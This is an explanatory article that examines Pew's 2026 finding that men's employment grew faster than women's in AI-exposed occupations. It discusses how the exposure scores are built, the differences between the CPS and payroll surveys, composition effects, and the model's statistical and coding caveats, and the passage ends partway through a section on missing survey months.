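# Pew's 2026 finding that men gained more jobs than women in AI-exposed occupations

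## What Pew reported and the job market it describes

On 22 October 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, published an analysis of men's and women's employment in the occupations that generative AI could affect most. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text, computer code or images on request. The analysis, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), compared the number of US men and women at work in 2017–19 with the number between January 2023 and June 2026. In occupations with more exposure to AI, women's employment grew more slowly than men's.

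AI exposure here means how far generative AI could do, or help with, an occupation's important tasks, whether or not anyone in it uses the technology. Pew scores exposure from 0, for the least exposed occupation in the analysis, up to 3.5. Its main result is that men's employment grew by 6.3% for each additional point and women's by 0.2%, according to a staff report on the news site Fingerlakes1.com, *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026). These figures compare different occupations, each with a fixed score. When two occupations were a point apart, growth in men's employment was typically about six percentage points higher in the more exposed one, while growth in women's employment was nearly the same in both.

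Smith's chart shows the two ends of the estimated lines. At a score of 0, women did better than men, with employment 0.1% lower than in 2017–19, compared with 4.9% lower for men. At 3.5, men's employment was 17.8% higher and women's 0.5% higher. The overall gap comes almost entirely from the men's line, which rises by more than 22 points while the women's is nearly flat. Results for women differed widely by education, with declines among those without a bachelor's degree.

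The occupations most exposed to AI gained workers overall. For men and women together, employment grew by an estimated 9.3% at the top of the exposure scale and fell by about 2.6% at the bottom. Pew did not report that AI is destroying women's jobs.

The percentages also describe changes in the number of people employed, not in men's and women's shares of an occupation. If an occupation goes from 100 men and 100 women to 110 men and 105 women, women's employment grows by 5%, but their share falls from 50% to just under 49%. Women's share falls whenever their employment grows more slowly than men's, even if no woman loses a job. A head count also doesn't show what happened to the people who left. A woman who leaves reception work to train as a nurse lowers the count of receptionists just as much as one who is dismissed.

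Pew did not attribute the gap to AI. Smith called it an early sign and wrote that it is too soon to know whether these tools will add or remove jobs in the long run, and Pew noted that other developments affected employment between the two periods. Pew's baseline ends in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT's debut in late 2022, the starting date Fortune (2026) uses in its coverage of AI and jobs. Pew excluded 2020–22 from the comparison, but changes in those years can still affect the later figures. If an occupation lost women during the pandemic and never replaced them, the 2023–26 count would include that loss even though AI did not cause it.

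### From growth rates to "vulnerability"

Four days after Pew published, Axios ran the result under a stronger headline, *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026). Adkins reported Pew's percentages correctly and stated that the analysis does not establish whether AI caused the changes, but wrote that the issue was important because women could face greater economic disruption than men as AI reshapes the workplace.

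The headline differs from Pew's estimate in two ways. "Vulnerability" refers to what AI may do to people, whereas Pew estimated how employment had already changed, from whatever cause. The phrase "women's jobs" is the bigger problem, because Pew compared men's and women's job growth within the same occupation, and a male accountant and a female accountant have the same exposure score. The numbers of men and women in such jobs grew at different rates, and the exposure score can't explain that difference.

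CBS News' *AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds* covered a separate study of the jobs women hold, which attributed women's vulnerability to the functions of their jobs and not to their competence as workers. The researchers also judged that roughly 70% of workers in AI-exposed roles could probably move to a new job with similar pay if they were displaced. People's prospects after losing a job are much closer to the ordinary meaning of vulnerability than job growth is. Pew's growth rates don't measure those prospects, so they can't support the same conclusion, even if it happens to be right.

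### The data, and who does what work

Pew drew on two main government sources. One is O\*NET, the Labor Department's database of the tasks and requirements of occupations, which Pew used to derive AI-exposure scores for 480 occupations. Work that consists of reading, writing and analysing information tends to score high. Software developers score 3.10 and construction laborers 0.70. A score of 0 means that no other occupation in the analysis scored lower, not that AI could help with nothing in that occupation.

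The head counts come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). According to the BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026), interviewers ask about everyone in the household aged 16 or over, and a person who did any paid work in the reference week counts as employed. A receptionist who works five hours a week therefore adds as much to the total as one who works forty.

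The better-known monthly jobs figure comes from a different survey, which covers the payrolls of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. It is the more precise of the two: a monthly change in total employment of about 122,000 is statistically significant in the payroll survey, against about 650,000 in the CPS. But it classifies jobs by industry, meaning the employer's line of business, so an accountant at a hospital appears under health care. An analysis of occupations needs the CPS, and pooling several years of it, as Pew did, steadies the estimates. (The later period has one hole in it, October 2025, when a government shutdown stopped data collection.)

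American men and women still do rather different work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women held 76.6% of payroll jobs in private education and health services in October 2026, 28.7% in manufacturing and 14.4% in construction. This uneven spread, which economists call composition, also affects how exposed each sex is to AI. The Pew Research Center observed in a 2023 report that men are more likely than women to do physical or manual work, such as construction, production and repair, and that this work is among the least exposed.

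Women also hold many jobs with low exposure to AI. Secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives fall in the middle or upper part of Pew's scale, but home health aides score only 1.14 and medical assistants 1.54. Care jobs make up a large part of women's employment, and recent job growth has been in care.

### Why women can gain most of the new jobs and still trail

Pew's result may seem odd to anyone who follows the monthly jobs reports, because recent news has been about men falling behind. Women's payroll jobs rose by 608,000, from 79.185 million in October 2025 to 79.793 million in October 2026. That is about 69% of the net growth reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*.

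The imbalance looks larger in later data. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and revisions took 78,000 off the September and October totals, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Women's payroll employment still rose by 36,000 that month. Baker's *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report* (2026) reported that women gained 84.6% of the past year's new jobs.

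Percentages like these fluctuate because total job growth is so small. The first estimate for August 2026 was 162,000 new jobs, and *Who runs the labor market?* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that women accounted for 98% of them. The Bureau later revised the August total to 133,000, and then to 186,000. The direction is not in much doubt, but no single month's share deserves much weight.

The choice of survey explains part of the puzzle. Mathis (2026), in *Men are losing ground in the job market. But are women gaining?*, relayed a report that women had outnumbered men in the workforce for eight straight months, the longest such stretch since 2010. That fits the payroll survey, where women hold 50.1% of jobs. In the CPS, men still outnumber women, with 85.7 million men and 77.9 million women employed in October. The CPS counts each employed person once, including farm workers and people who run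 their own unincorporated businesses. The payroll survey leaves out both groups and counts someone with two payroll jobs twice.

The CPS and the payroll data also differ on recent changes. From June to October 2026, men's employment rose by 867,000 and women's by 484,000 in the CPS, the opposite of the payroll pattern. Changes of that size over a few months are not far above the noise in a household survey, so they do not prove that men have regained the lead. The difference is still a reason not to compare a payroll headline directly with an analysis that uses the CPS.

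Composition is the larger part of the answer. The example below illustrates this with an economy that has just two occupations, home health aides and software developers, using Pew's scores and invented head counts.

| Occupation (exposure score) | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home health aides (1.14) | 800 | 960 | 200 | 240 |
| Software developers (3.10) | 200 | 202 | 800 | 840 |
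| Both occupations | 1,000 | 1,162 | 1,000 | 1,080 |

Women take 162 of the 242 new jobs, or two-thirds. Their total employment grows by 16%, twice the rate for men. Yet women's employment doesn't grow faster than men's in any occupation. Among aides, both grow by 20%. Among software developers, women's employment grows by 1% and men's by 5%. Women gain more jobs overall only because most of them started as aides, the occupation that grew most.

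Pew removes that advantage by comparing men's and women's growth within the same occupation. In the example, this comparison would show no gap among aides and a four-point gap among developers, so the gap widens with exposure. Women got most of the new jobs in this small economy, but their growth trailed men's in the exposed occupation.

In the example, the low-exposure occupation grows fastest for both sexes, whereas Pew's line for men rises with exposure. These are consistent because a line through 480 occupations can slope upwards even when a few fast-growing, low-exposure occupations lie far above it.

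Real payroll data, broken down by industry rather than occupation, show the same mechanism. Konczal (2026), in *Why Are Women Over 100% of Jobs Gained Under Trump's Second Term?*, found that women gained 765,000 payroll jobs between December 2024 and August 2026, while men lost 6,000. Private education and health services added about a million jobs, more than the economy's net gain.

Konczal then split women's gain into the part that came from female-heavy industries growing faster than others and the part that came from women's share rising within industries. The first part accounted for 84% of the gain when the economy was divided into eleven broad sectors. It accounted for 103% when the economy was divided into 102 industries, because women's share within those industries had slipped slightly, which made the second part negative. Konczal's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration,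 but the arithmetic uses official data and a standard method, and the code is public. Others explain the gain the same way. *Female-Dominated Industries Driving Payroll Growth* (O'Trakoun, 2025) found that the industries adding most to job growth in May 2025 employed more women than average. The economist Justin Wolfers, whom Mathis quotes, also credits the growth of health care and other fields where women were already the majority.

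The slight decline within industries is compatible with Pew's finding but does little to confirm it, because an industry contains many occupations and Konczal did not measure AI exposure. The dates also differ. By Konczal's figures, women took 53% of new payroll jobs in 2023 and 2024, and nearly all of them only in the last 18 of the 42 months that Pew compared with 2017–19.

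## How an occupation gets its AI exposure score

Pew's headline figures are growth rates per point of exposure, so interpreting them requires knowing what a point measures. Pew started from the task information in version 30.3 of O\*NET. To produce scores from it, a person or a machine must judge how much generative AI could do or help with each task. Those judgements must then be combined into one number per occupation, and O\*NET's detailed occupations must be matched to the broader ones used in the CPS.

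### From tasks to a score

It is unclear who or what rated the tasks for the 2026 scores. Pew's researchers did the rating themselves in a similar 2023 study. Other teams have used AI specialists, paid online respondents or language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The choice of rater can affect the scores considerably. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that one widely used method produces notably different scores when a newer model does the rating.

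O\*NET also rates how essential each task is to an occupation, and Pew's score reflects what AI could do for the important tasks. Pew's exact formula is unclear too, but the simplest way to account for importance is a weighted average. For example, an invented office job has three tasks, each rated from 0 (AI is no help) to 2 (AI could do most of it). Drafting letters is rated 2 for exposure and 5 for importance, keeping a diary is rated 1 and 3, and showing visitors around is rated 0 and 2. The plain average of the exposure ratings is 1.0. Weighting them by importance gives (2×5 + 1×3 + 0×2) ÷ 10, or 1.3, which is higher because the most exposed task is also the most important.

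The CPS classifies work less finely than O\*NET does, so for its 2023 study the Pew Research Center had to fit 873 O\*NET occupations into 485 CPS ones. The 480 occupations of 2026 must have come from a similar merger. *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* lists federal employment estimates for May 2023 among the inputs. Judging by what the merger requires, these estimates probably served as weights, since they give the number of workers in each detailed occupation, which the CPS can't supply.

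Suppose one CPS occupation covers two detailed ones, with 90,000 people doing work that scores 1 and 10,000 doing work that scores 3. A simple average would be 2, but weighting by employment gives 1.2, which is close to the score for most of these workers. Taking the weights from a single date also keeps the score fixed, so an occupation doesn't become more exposed merely because its mix of workers changed between 2017–19 and 2023–26.

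Merging can distort Pew's comparison of men with women, though. If most of those 10,000 people were women, they would still get a score of 1.2. If their job then shrank, the data would show women losing jobs relative to men within a low-exposure occupation, rather than a decline in a highly exposed, mostly female job. Comparing men and women under the same CPS title removes most, but not all, of the difference in the work they do.

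### What the scale means

Of the occupations Pew gave as examples, construction laborers (0.70) and carpenters (0.80) are the least exposed. Home health aides score 1.14, medical assistants 1.54 and bank tellers 1.64. Accountants and auditors (3.09), software developers (3.10) and financial managers (3.20) score much higher. The order is roughly what one would expect, with physical work at the low end. But given how much of their work is routine information processing, tellers score surprisingly low, about the same as medical assistants and nearly a point and a half below accountants.

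Zero on the scale marks the least exposed occupation, not necessarily one with no exposure. Software developers score twice as high as medical assistants, but that doesn't make them twice as exposed, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. A score near 3.5 means that few occupations score higher, not that AI can do nearly everything in the job.

Growth per point also relies on the assumption that a one-point difference represents the same amount of exposure anywhere on the scale. The step from construction laborers (0.70) to a score of 1.70, for example, has to represent as much additional exposure as the step from 2.10 to software developers (3.10). Because the scores come from judgements of tasks, this is true only if the raters' categories are evenly spaced. There is no obvious way to check that they are, so the ranking of occupations is easier to defend than the distances between them.

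### Pew's earlier method

Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023) used a coarser measure. It covered AI in general, including software that drives cars or reads medical scans, whereas the 2026 scores concern generative AI. The researchers rated 41 work activities that O\*NET applies to every occupation, such as "getting information", as having low, medium or high exposure. An occupation's exposure depended on which of these activities were most important in it. Judicial law clerks and web developers were rated highly exposed because both jobs centre on gathering and analysing information and working with computers.

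According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Pew then classed jobs as most exposed if they ranked in the top 25% for highly exposed activities, and as least exposed if they ranked in the top 25% for activities with low exposure. Pew Research Center's *Exposure of workers to AI* reported that, by this measure, 19% of US workers were in the most exposed jobs in 2022 and 23% were in the least exposed.

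The 2023 study reported shares of the workforce in a single year. It described who held exposed jobs but did not estimate whether those jobs were growing, so it provides no earlier trend to compare with the 2026 result. The two sets of scores also differ too much in subject and method for a comparison to show how much an occupation's exposure has risen.

The 2026 score keeps one feature of Pew's 2023 method, which is that it covers both tasks that AI could perform and tasks it could assist with. In 2023 Pew counted a job as more exposed if AI could either perform its most important activities entirely or help with them. Its researchers judged that AI could replace people, at least to a degree, in analysing data and could help people who work with computers, and both judgements raised an occupation's exposure.

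### Exposure and actual use

An exposure score estimates what AI could do, and one reasonable test of it is whether people in exposed occupations use AI more. Bick and colleagues, in a working paper that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis issued in August 2026, tested this with an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. They used four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 respondents, and weighted the answers to match the CPS. Workers named their occupation, saw its ten most important O\*NET tasks, and ticked the ones that were part of their job. They then ticked the ones for which they regularly used generative AI.

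By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job. The true figure may be higher because people can overlook AI built into other software.

The team then compared adoption in each occupation with six existing exposure scores, not including Pew's. The score that matched adoption most closely, which Edward Felten and two co-authors built from the abilities an occupation requires, explained 53% of the variation between occupations. This means that predicting adoption from the score makes the squared errors 53% smaller than guessing the overall average for every occupation. A score based on patents explained 23%. The paper's summary gives the range as 5% to 53%, but its charts include a machine-learning score from 2018 that explained less than 1%.

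The other three scores all come from Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, who counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. All three rest on ratings of the same tasks by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, but they differ in how they treat tasks for which the model would need additional software. The score that leaves those tasks out explains 4.5% of the variation in adoption, the one that counts them at half weight explains 40%, and the one that counts them in full explains 50%. Because that one decision changes the results so much, and Pew had to make similar decisions, the results for other scores are a poor guide to how well Pew's would predict adoption.

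No score could explain all of the variation in adoption rates, because the rates are estimates. The analysis included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and at that sample size a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Some of the unexplained half is therefore noise, but the prediction errors also follow a pattern. The table shows some of the largest errors, based on the broadest of the Eloundou scores.

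| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |
| Information security analysts | 57.3% | 85.4% |
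| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |

The figure for construction equipment operators may be noise. The pattern in clerical jobs is less likely to be, since so many of them miss in the same direction. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules on confidential data, standardised procedures and limited technical skills may hold clerical workers back, while people with more freedom in their work, such as chief executives, adopt AI sooner. The table also shows how much scores can disagree. The Eloundou measure puts tellers level with chief executives, whereas Pew puts them near the middle of its scale.

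Pew's result depends heavily on secretarial, reception and customer service jobs because they are common among women without a bachelor's degree. When a company installs software that answers its phones, AI replaces the receptionist's work without the receptionist ever using it, so the change wouldn't show up in a survey of workers' AI use. Low AI use among receptionists is therefore weak evidence on whether AI is replacing them, though it is good evidence that AI isn't making them more productive.

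Occupation is also a weak predictor of whether an individual uses AI at work. A worker's exact occupation explains about 18% of the variation in who uses it, and the two best exposure scores explain 8% to 9%. In most occupations, some people use AI while many of their colleagues do not. An exposure score is the same for everyone in an occupation, so it can't reflect these differences, including any between men and women.

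### Scores that include usage

Exposure scores would be better if they included data on actual AI use, and the federal government has partly done this. On 27 August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a classification of 831 occupations by AI exposure. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains in detail the classification, which combines five outside sources. Three are theoretical scores, including Felten's and Eloundou's. The other two use records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, which the two companies' researchers matched to O\*NET tasks or work activities.

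The BLS converted each source's scores to percentile ranks from 0 to 1. It took the median rank across the theoretical sources and the median across the usage sources, and then used a clustering algorithm to sort the occupations into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The very high group contains 206 occupations, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

Ranks avoid the problem of uneven points because they show only the order of occupations, not the distances between them. An occupation at 0.8 has a higher score than 80% of the others, whether by a little or a lot. But Pew wanted to calculate growth per point, which isn't possible with four categories.

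Using five sources should also make the result less dependent on any one team's judgement, but three of the five rely at least partly on Eloundou's work. One is Eloundou's own score, another is a theoretical score that applies the same framework with a different language model, and the third is Anthropic's measure, which counts a task only if Eloundou's ratings class it as exposed. The BLS also acknowledges that the theoretical scores assume the AI capabilities of mid-2023 at the latest. That was early in the second period of Pew's comparison, and models have improved greatly since.

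Conversation records are more current, but each platform has its own kind of customer. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52% on the business version (Yin and Ogut, 2026, *Who Uses AI?*). Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but account for 0.7% of conversations. A score built from such records measures partly what AI can do in an occupation and partly how many of its workers are customers.

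Yin and Ogut tested how much this matters using an existing score that weights Eloundou's task ratings by each occupation's share of Claude conversations. They rebuilt the score ten times, changing only the conversation data, which came from several releases of Claude records and from Copilot. For each version, they estimated how employment in exposed occupations changed after 2022, using 13.1 million records from a Census Bureau survey for 2015 to 2024.

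The estimated link between AI exposure and employment varied in size by a factor of 1.9. Replacing consumer conversations with business ones reversed its sign, even though both came from the same company and the same family of models. Reweighting the conversations to match the actual workforce shrank the estimate by 42% for Copilot and by 93% for Claude, leaving the Claude estimate indistinguishable from zero. A researcher could therefore find that AI exposure is associated with falling employment, rising employment or no change, depending on which chat records they used.

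Matching conversations to tasks is difficult because the software usually doesn't know the user's occupation. It probably counts a lawyer who asks for help with a contract as an editor, for example. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT messages are matched to "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers.

Pew's score avoids these problems because it doesn't use conversation records. It doesn't change when a company alters its prices or signs up a large employer, and that stability is an advantage for a comparison that goes back to 2017. But the score doesn't measure whether people are actually using AI where they could.

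### Why exposure doesn't predict job growth

Even a perfect exposure score would not predict whether an occupation will grow or shrink. AI can do a task in a worker's place (automation) or help a worker do it (augmentation), and Pew's score counts both. Two occupations can therefore have the same score even if AI replaces workers in one and makes them more productive in the other.

Some evidence suggests that the difference between automating and augmenting work matters for employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. They found that employment changes following the spread of generative AI occurred mainly in occupations where AI automates work. A score that adds automation and augmentation together would average those occupations with others where employment changed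 little.

Separating automation from augmentation would help, but it wouldn't show whether employment will rise or fall. Suppose ten people write 100 reports a month, and AI halves the time each report takes. This is augmentation, since people still write every report. If clients still want 100 reports, the firm needs only five people. If reports become cheaper and clients want 300, it needs fifteen. Exposure is the same in both cases, but employment depends on demand, which a list of tasks doesn't measure.

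Automating part of an occupation's work can leave the number of jobs unchanged or even raise it if the remaining tasks still need people. Software may prepare every figure in an audit, for example, but an accountant still has to question the client and sign the result. All five sources behind the BLS categories treat an occupation's tasks, abilities or activities as independent of one another, so they don't account for such bottlenecks.

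The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) warns that its exposure categories are not employment forecasts and do not distinguish automation from augmentation. TechInformed noted that customer service representatives and web developers both have "very high" exposure, yet the BLS expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, between 2025 and 2035 and the number of web developers to grow by nearly 4%. For broader groups, the bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) shows office and administrative support jobs falling by 4.0% and computer and mathematical jobs growing by 7.3%.

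In a presentation on its methods, the Bureau of Labor Statistics explained that it had used exposure scores to choose which occupations to examine for the effects of generative AI. It then researched those occupations separately. From that research, it came to expect job losses in several business and office administration occupations and a mixed effect in computing. These projections may turn out to be wrong.

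Pew's finding that employment grew in the most exposed occupations therefore doesn't prove that AI mostly helps workers in those occupations. An exposed occupation may also shrink because of other technologies. The BLS projects that the number of switchboard operators will fall by 26% by 2035, and it attributes the decline of telephone and switchboard jobs to automated phone systems. It projects the same percentage decline for data entry keyers, and cites AI, mobile data capture and software that reads printed text as causes.

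## How Pew estimates job growth for men and women

Pew uses the CPS to find how many men and how many women worked in each of the 480 occupations in 2017–19 and between January 2023 and June 2026. From these counts it calculates 960 growth rates, one for men and one for women in each occupation. It then fits one line to the men's rates and another to the women's to relate growth to the occupations' exposure scores. Pew's headline percentages describe those two lines, not the change in any particular occupation.

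### From survey answers to growth rates

CPS interviewers ask employed people what work they do, and the Census Bureau assigns an occupation code to each answer. A person with two jobs is counted only in the main one. Each person in the sample has a weight, the number of people in the population they represent. Adding up the weights of the women coded as accountants in March 2018 gives an estimate of how many female accountants there were that month.

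The CPS sampled about 150,000 people a month, according to *A New Approach to Industry and Occupation Recoding in the CPS* (Pollard 2019), so each person represented roughly 2,200 Americans. An occupation with 60,000 men would have had fewer than 30 of them in the sample. Counts that small fluctuate from month to month, so Pew pools several years of data. Leaving out 2020–22 keeps the worst months of the pandemic out of both averages.

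The later period is longer than the earlier one, so the comparison has to use average monthly employment. If an occupation averaged 200,000 women in 2017–19 and 210,000 in the later period, women's employment in it grew by 5%. The midpoints of the two periods, mid-2018 and the start of October 2024, are a little over six years apart, so 5% amounts to less than 1% a year.

An average also doesn't show when a change happened. If an occupation employed 100,000 women in 2017–19, 104,000 in 2023 and 2024, and 92,000 from January 2025, its average for the later period would be about 99,000. The calculation would show a fall of 1%, even though women's employment ended the period 8% below the baseline. AI tools improved greatly over those three and a half years. If they have begun to affect employment only recently, Pew's method would understate the effect.

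### The two fitted lines

In Smith's chart, the men's line rises from −4.9% at a score of 0 to +17.8% at 3.5, and the women's rises from −0.1% to +0.5% over the same range. These endpoints and the growth per point (6.3% for men and 0.2% for women) indicate the probable form of the model.

If each point added a fixed number of percentage points, men's growth would start at −4.9% and gain 6.3 points at a time, reaching about 17% at a score of 3.5. Pew's figure is 17.8%, too far off for rounding to explain. Compounding gives the right answer:

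0.951 × 1.063^3.5 ≈ 1.178

The same calculation for women, 0.999 × 1.002^3.5, gives 1.006, which matches the published 0.5% after allowing for rounding. So the model probably calculates the ratio of later to earlier employment by multiplying a starting value (0.951 for men, 0.999 for women) by a growth factor (1.063 or 1.002) raised to the power of the exposure score. This is an inference from the published figures, but models of this type are common. Economists usually estimate them by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the employment ratio.

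Dividing the men's formula by the women's shows how the number of men per woman changed within an occupation. That ratio grew by about 6% more for each additional point of exposure. An occupation with an exposure of 3.5 that began with 100 men and 100 women would end with about 118 men and still about 100 women, so women's share would fall from 50% to 46%.

The table applies the inferred formulas to some of Pew's example occupations. The figures at 0 and 3.5 are Pew's own.

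| Exposure score | Occupation with that score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Least exposed in the analysis | −4.9% | −0.1% |
| 0.70 | Construction laborers | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.14 | Home health aides | +2.0% | +0.1% |
| 1.54 | Medical assistants | +4.5% | +0.2% |
| 3.10 | Software developers | +15% | +0.5% |
| 3.5 | Top of the scale | +17.8% | +0.5% |

These estimates are points on the lines, and actual job growth in an occupation can be far from them. At the software developers' score, the model estimates growth of about 15% for men, or a little over 2% a year. The actual number of male software developers may have grown by 40% or not at all, as long as other occupations with similar scores balance it out.

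The lines cross at a score of about 0.83, close to the carpenters' 0.80. Below 0.83, women's employment grew faster than men's, or shrank less. That range covers less than a quarter of the scale, and the gap is less than one percentage point for construction laborers, whose score of 0.70 is near the crossing point.

Pew's combined figure for men and women is −2.55% at the low end of the scale and 9.3% at the high end. Both figures lie about 51% of the way from the women's figure to the men's, so Pew seems to have averaged the two lines with nearly equal weights. The combined figure would be too high for a highly exposed occupation in which most workers are women. If women held 80% of the jobs, the two lines would imply growth of about 4% at a score of 3.5, not 9.3%.

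### Large percentages from small groups

A growth rate doesn't show how many people it covers. For example, if an occupation has 60,000 men and gains 12,000 more, men's employment rises by 20%. If it also has 2 million women and loses 40,000 of them, women's employment falls by 2%. Men's growth accounts for most of the 22-percentage-point gap, even though women lose more than three times as many jobs as men gain and the occupation shrinks by 28,000 jobs overall.

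The example is invented, but clerical occupations do employ many women and few men. Men's growth rates in these occupations can be very high without much effect on men's total employment. The same happens for women in the occupations least exposed to AI, where a construction trade may employ so few women that a few thousand more would be a large percentage increase.

Small groups are also hard to measure. Over three years, an occupation with 60,000 men would supply about 1,000 CPS interviews. These would come from only about 150 different men, because the CPS interviews each household for four months, skips eight and then interviews it for four more. By a rough calculation that treats the CPS as a simple random sample, the margin of error on that 20% rise would be between 10 and 25 percentage points, depending on how much new information the repeat interviews add. Most people do the same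 work from one month to the next, so the margin is probably closer to 25 points, which would make a real 20% increase hard to distinguish from no change.

Errors of this kind affect the lines less than the estimates for individual occupations. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel over hundreds of occupations. They make the slopes less certain without pushing them in one direction. The data behind the chart include no margins of error, so outsiders can't easily judge how uncertain the slopes are. Splitting the workers into three education groups triples the number of counts to 5,760, so each count is based on fewer people.

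Noise can still bias an average of plain percentages. Suppose an occupation always has 60,000 men, but the survey's earlier estimate is equally likely to be 50,000 or 70,000, and its later estimate is correct. The measured change is then +20% or −14%, which averages +3% even though the number of men didn't change. This upward bias is larger for smaller groups, so it could inflate men's growth in mostly female office jobs and make the men's line too steep. Using logarithms removes the bias when the two periods are equally noisy. If Pew's model is multiplicative, as the endpoints suggest, this problem is probably minor.

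### How much each occupation counts

The lines also depend on how Pew weighted the occupations, which is unclear. If all 480 count equally, an occupation with 20,000 workers affects the result as much as one with 2 million, and the noisiest growth rates have a lot of influence. If each occupation counts in proportion to its size, the lines better describe most workers' experience, but a few very large occupations can determine the slope.

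A worse problem arises if the men's line is weighted toward the occupations where men work and the women's line toward those where women work. In an invented example, two occupations have the same high exposure score. Employment grows by 20% for both sexes in one and falls by 10% for both sexes in the other. If 90% of the men work in the growing occupation and 90% of the women in the shrinking one, separate weights show men's employment growing by 17% and women's falling by 7%, a 24-point gap that comes entirely from men and women working in different occupations.

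The gap disappears if each occupation has the same weight in both lines. In the example, men and women would then both have 5% growth. According to *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds*, Pew first compared men and women in the same occupation, then checked whether the gap widened with exposure. This method avoids the weighting problem. But the separate figures of 6.3% and 0.2% would still change with the weights, even if the difference between them held up.

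### What a straight line can hide

Pew uses one number for each sex to describe how job growth changes with each additional point of AI exposure. This works well if growth changes steadily with exposure, but otherwise the fitted line can show changes that didn't occur in any occupation.

For example, suppose four occupations have exposure scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Women's employment doesn't change in any of them, while men's rises by 16% in the highest-scoring occupation and doesn't change in the others. The best-fitting line for men rises from −3.2% at a score of 0 to 11.2% at a score of 3, crossing the women's flat line at about 0.67. Below that score, the line shows men doing worse than women, even though they did equally well in the occupation that scored 0. The apparent loss comes entirely from men's gain in the highest-scoring occupation. (The example uses ordinary percentages, but logarithms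 give much the same result.)

Pew's lines have the same general shape. The reversal at low exposure may be real, but it could also come from a burst of hiring of men in a few highly exposed occupations. A plot of all 480 occupations, or separate averages for the lower, middle and upper parts of the scale, would show which explanation is right. Until then, the finding that the gap tends to widen with exposure is more reliable than the exact figures at 0 and 3.5, where the lines are based on the fewest occupations.

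### New occupation codes in 2020

The CPS changed its occupation codes in January 2020. The 2017–19 data use a scheme from 2010, and *occ18*, the Economic Policy Institute's guide to the data, lists a 2018 scheme for every month since the change. All of Pew's earlier data therefore use the old codes and all of its later data use the new ones, so leaving out 2020–22 doesn't avoid the change in codes.

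At the previous change of coding schemes, in 2011, the CPS added dozens of occupations, dropped some and redefined many others, sometimes without changing their titles, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical comparability of occupation and industry data from the Current Population Survey*. The BLS did not revise the older data and warned that they were not strictly comparable with the new data.

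Researchers get around this with a crosswalk, a table showing where the workers in each old code belong under the new scheme. To build one for an earlier change, the Census Bureau coded 146,686 people under both schemes, as Pollard describes. The matches are often imperfect. For example, about three-quarters of the jobs in the old industry code for gas and steam supply belonged under utilities, and nearly all the rest under transportation. Pollard assigned the entire code to utilities, the best available choice, but this put about a quarter of the jobs in the wrong place.

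A crosswalk that applies the same percentage to both sexes can distort a comparison of men and women, because they may divide differently between the new codes. The 2018 scheme, for example, split the single code for administrative services managers and facilities managers in two. Suppose the old code covered 100,000 men and 100,000 women, and that 80,000 of the men and 40,000 of the women were facilities managers. Overall, 60% of the workers belong in the facilities code. Applying that percentage to both sexes would put 60,000 men and 60,000 women there in 2017–19. The later data would then show the number of men in facilities management up by a third and the number of women down by a third, even if no one had changed jobs.

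Among administrative services managers, the error would be the opposite, a false gain for women. The two errors would change the slopes of Pew's lines only if the two occupations had different exposure scores. A crosswalk with separate percentages for men and women avoids the problem. Merging the new codes again also avoids it, but makes the exposure score less precise. Pew must have reconciled the schemes, since a code that exists in only one period has no growth rate, but it is unclear which method it used.

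The Census Bureau also changed how it checks people's answers. Since January 2020, it has moved people to a related occupation if their education doesn't support the one they report. The *CPS Basic JAN20-JUL20 Series Re-release* gives the example of someone who reports being a physician but has only some college education. That person now counts in a medical occupation that doesn't require a professional degree. The Bureau corrected programming errors in the new check in September 2020. The errors affected only January to July of that year, which Pew leaves out.

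The check applies throughout Pew's later period but not in the earlier one. It can make workers without a bachelor's degree seem to leave professional occupations, many of which have high exposure scores, when only the rule has changed. This is a more serious concern for Pew's results by education than for the totals for all men or all women in an occupation. Those totals should change less, because the check affects only certain occupations and most people in them have the required degree. A crosswalk between the old and new codes won't fix the problem unless the earlier data go through the same check.

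### Missing and unbalanced months

Pew's later period has data for only 41 of its 42 months because October 2025 is missing. The government suspended all CPS work from 1 October to 12 November that year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. The bureau has ruled out collecting the October data retroactively. Rodgers writes in *A Missing Piece* that the shutdown also delayed November's data collection.

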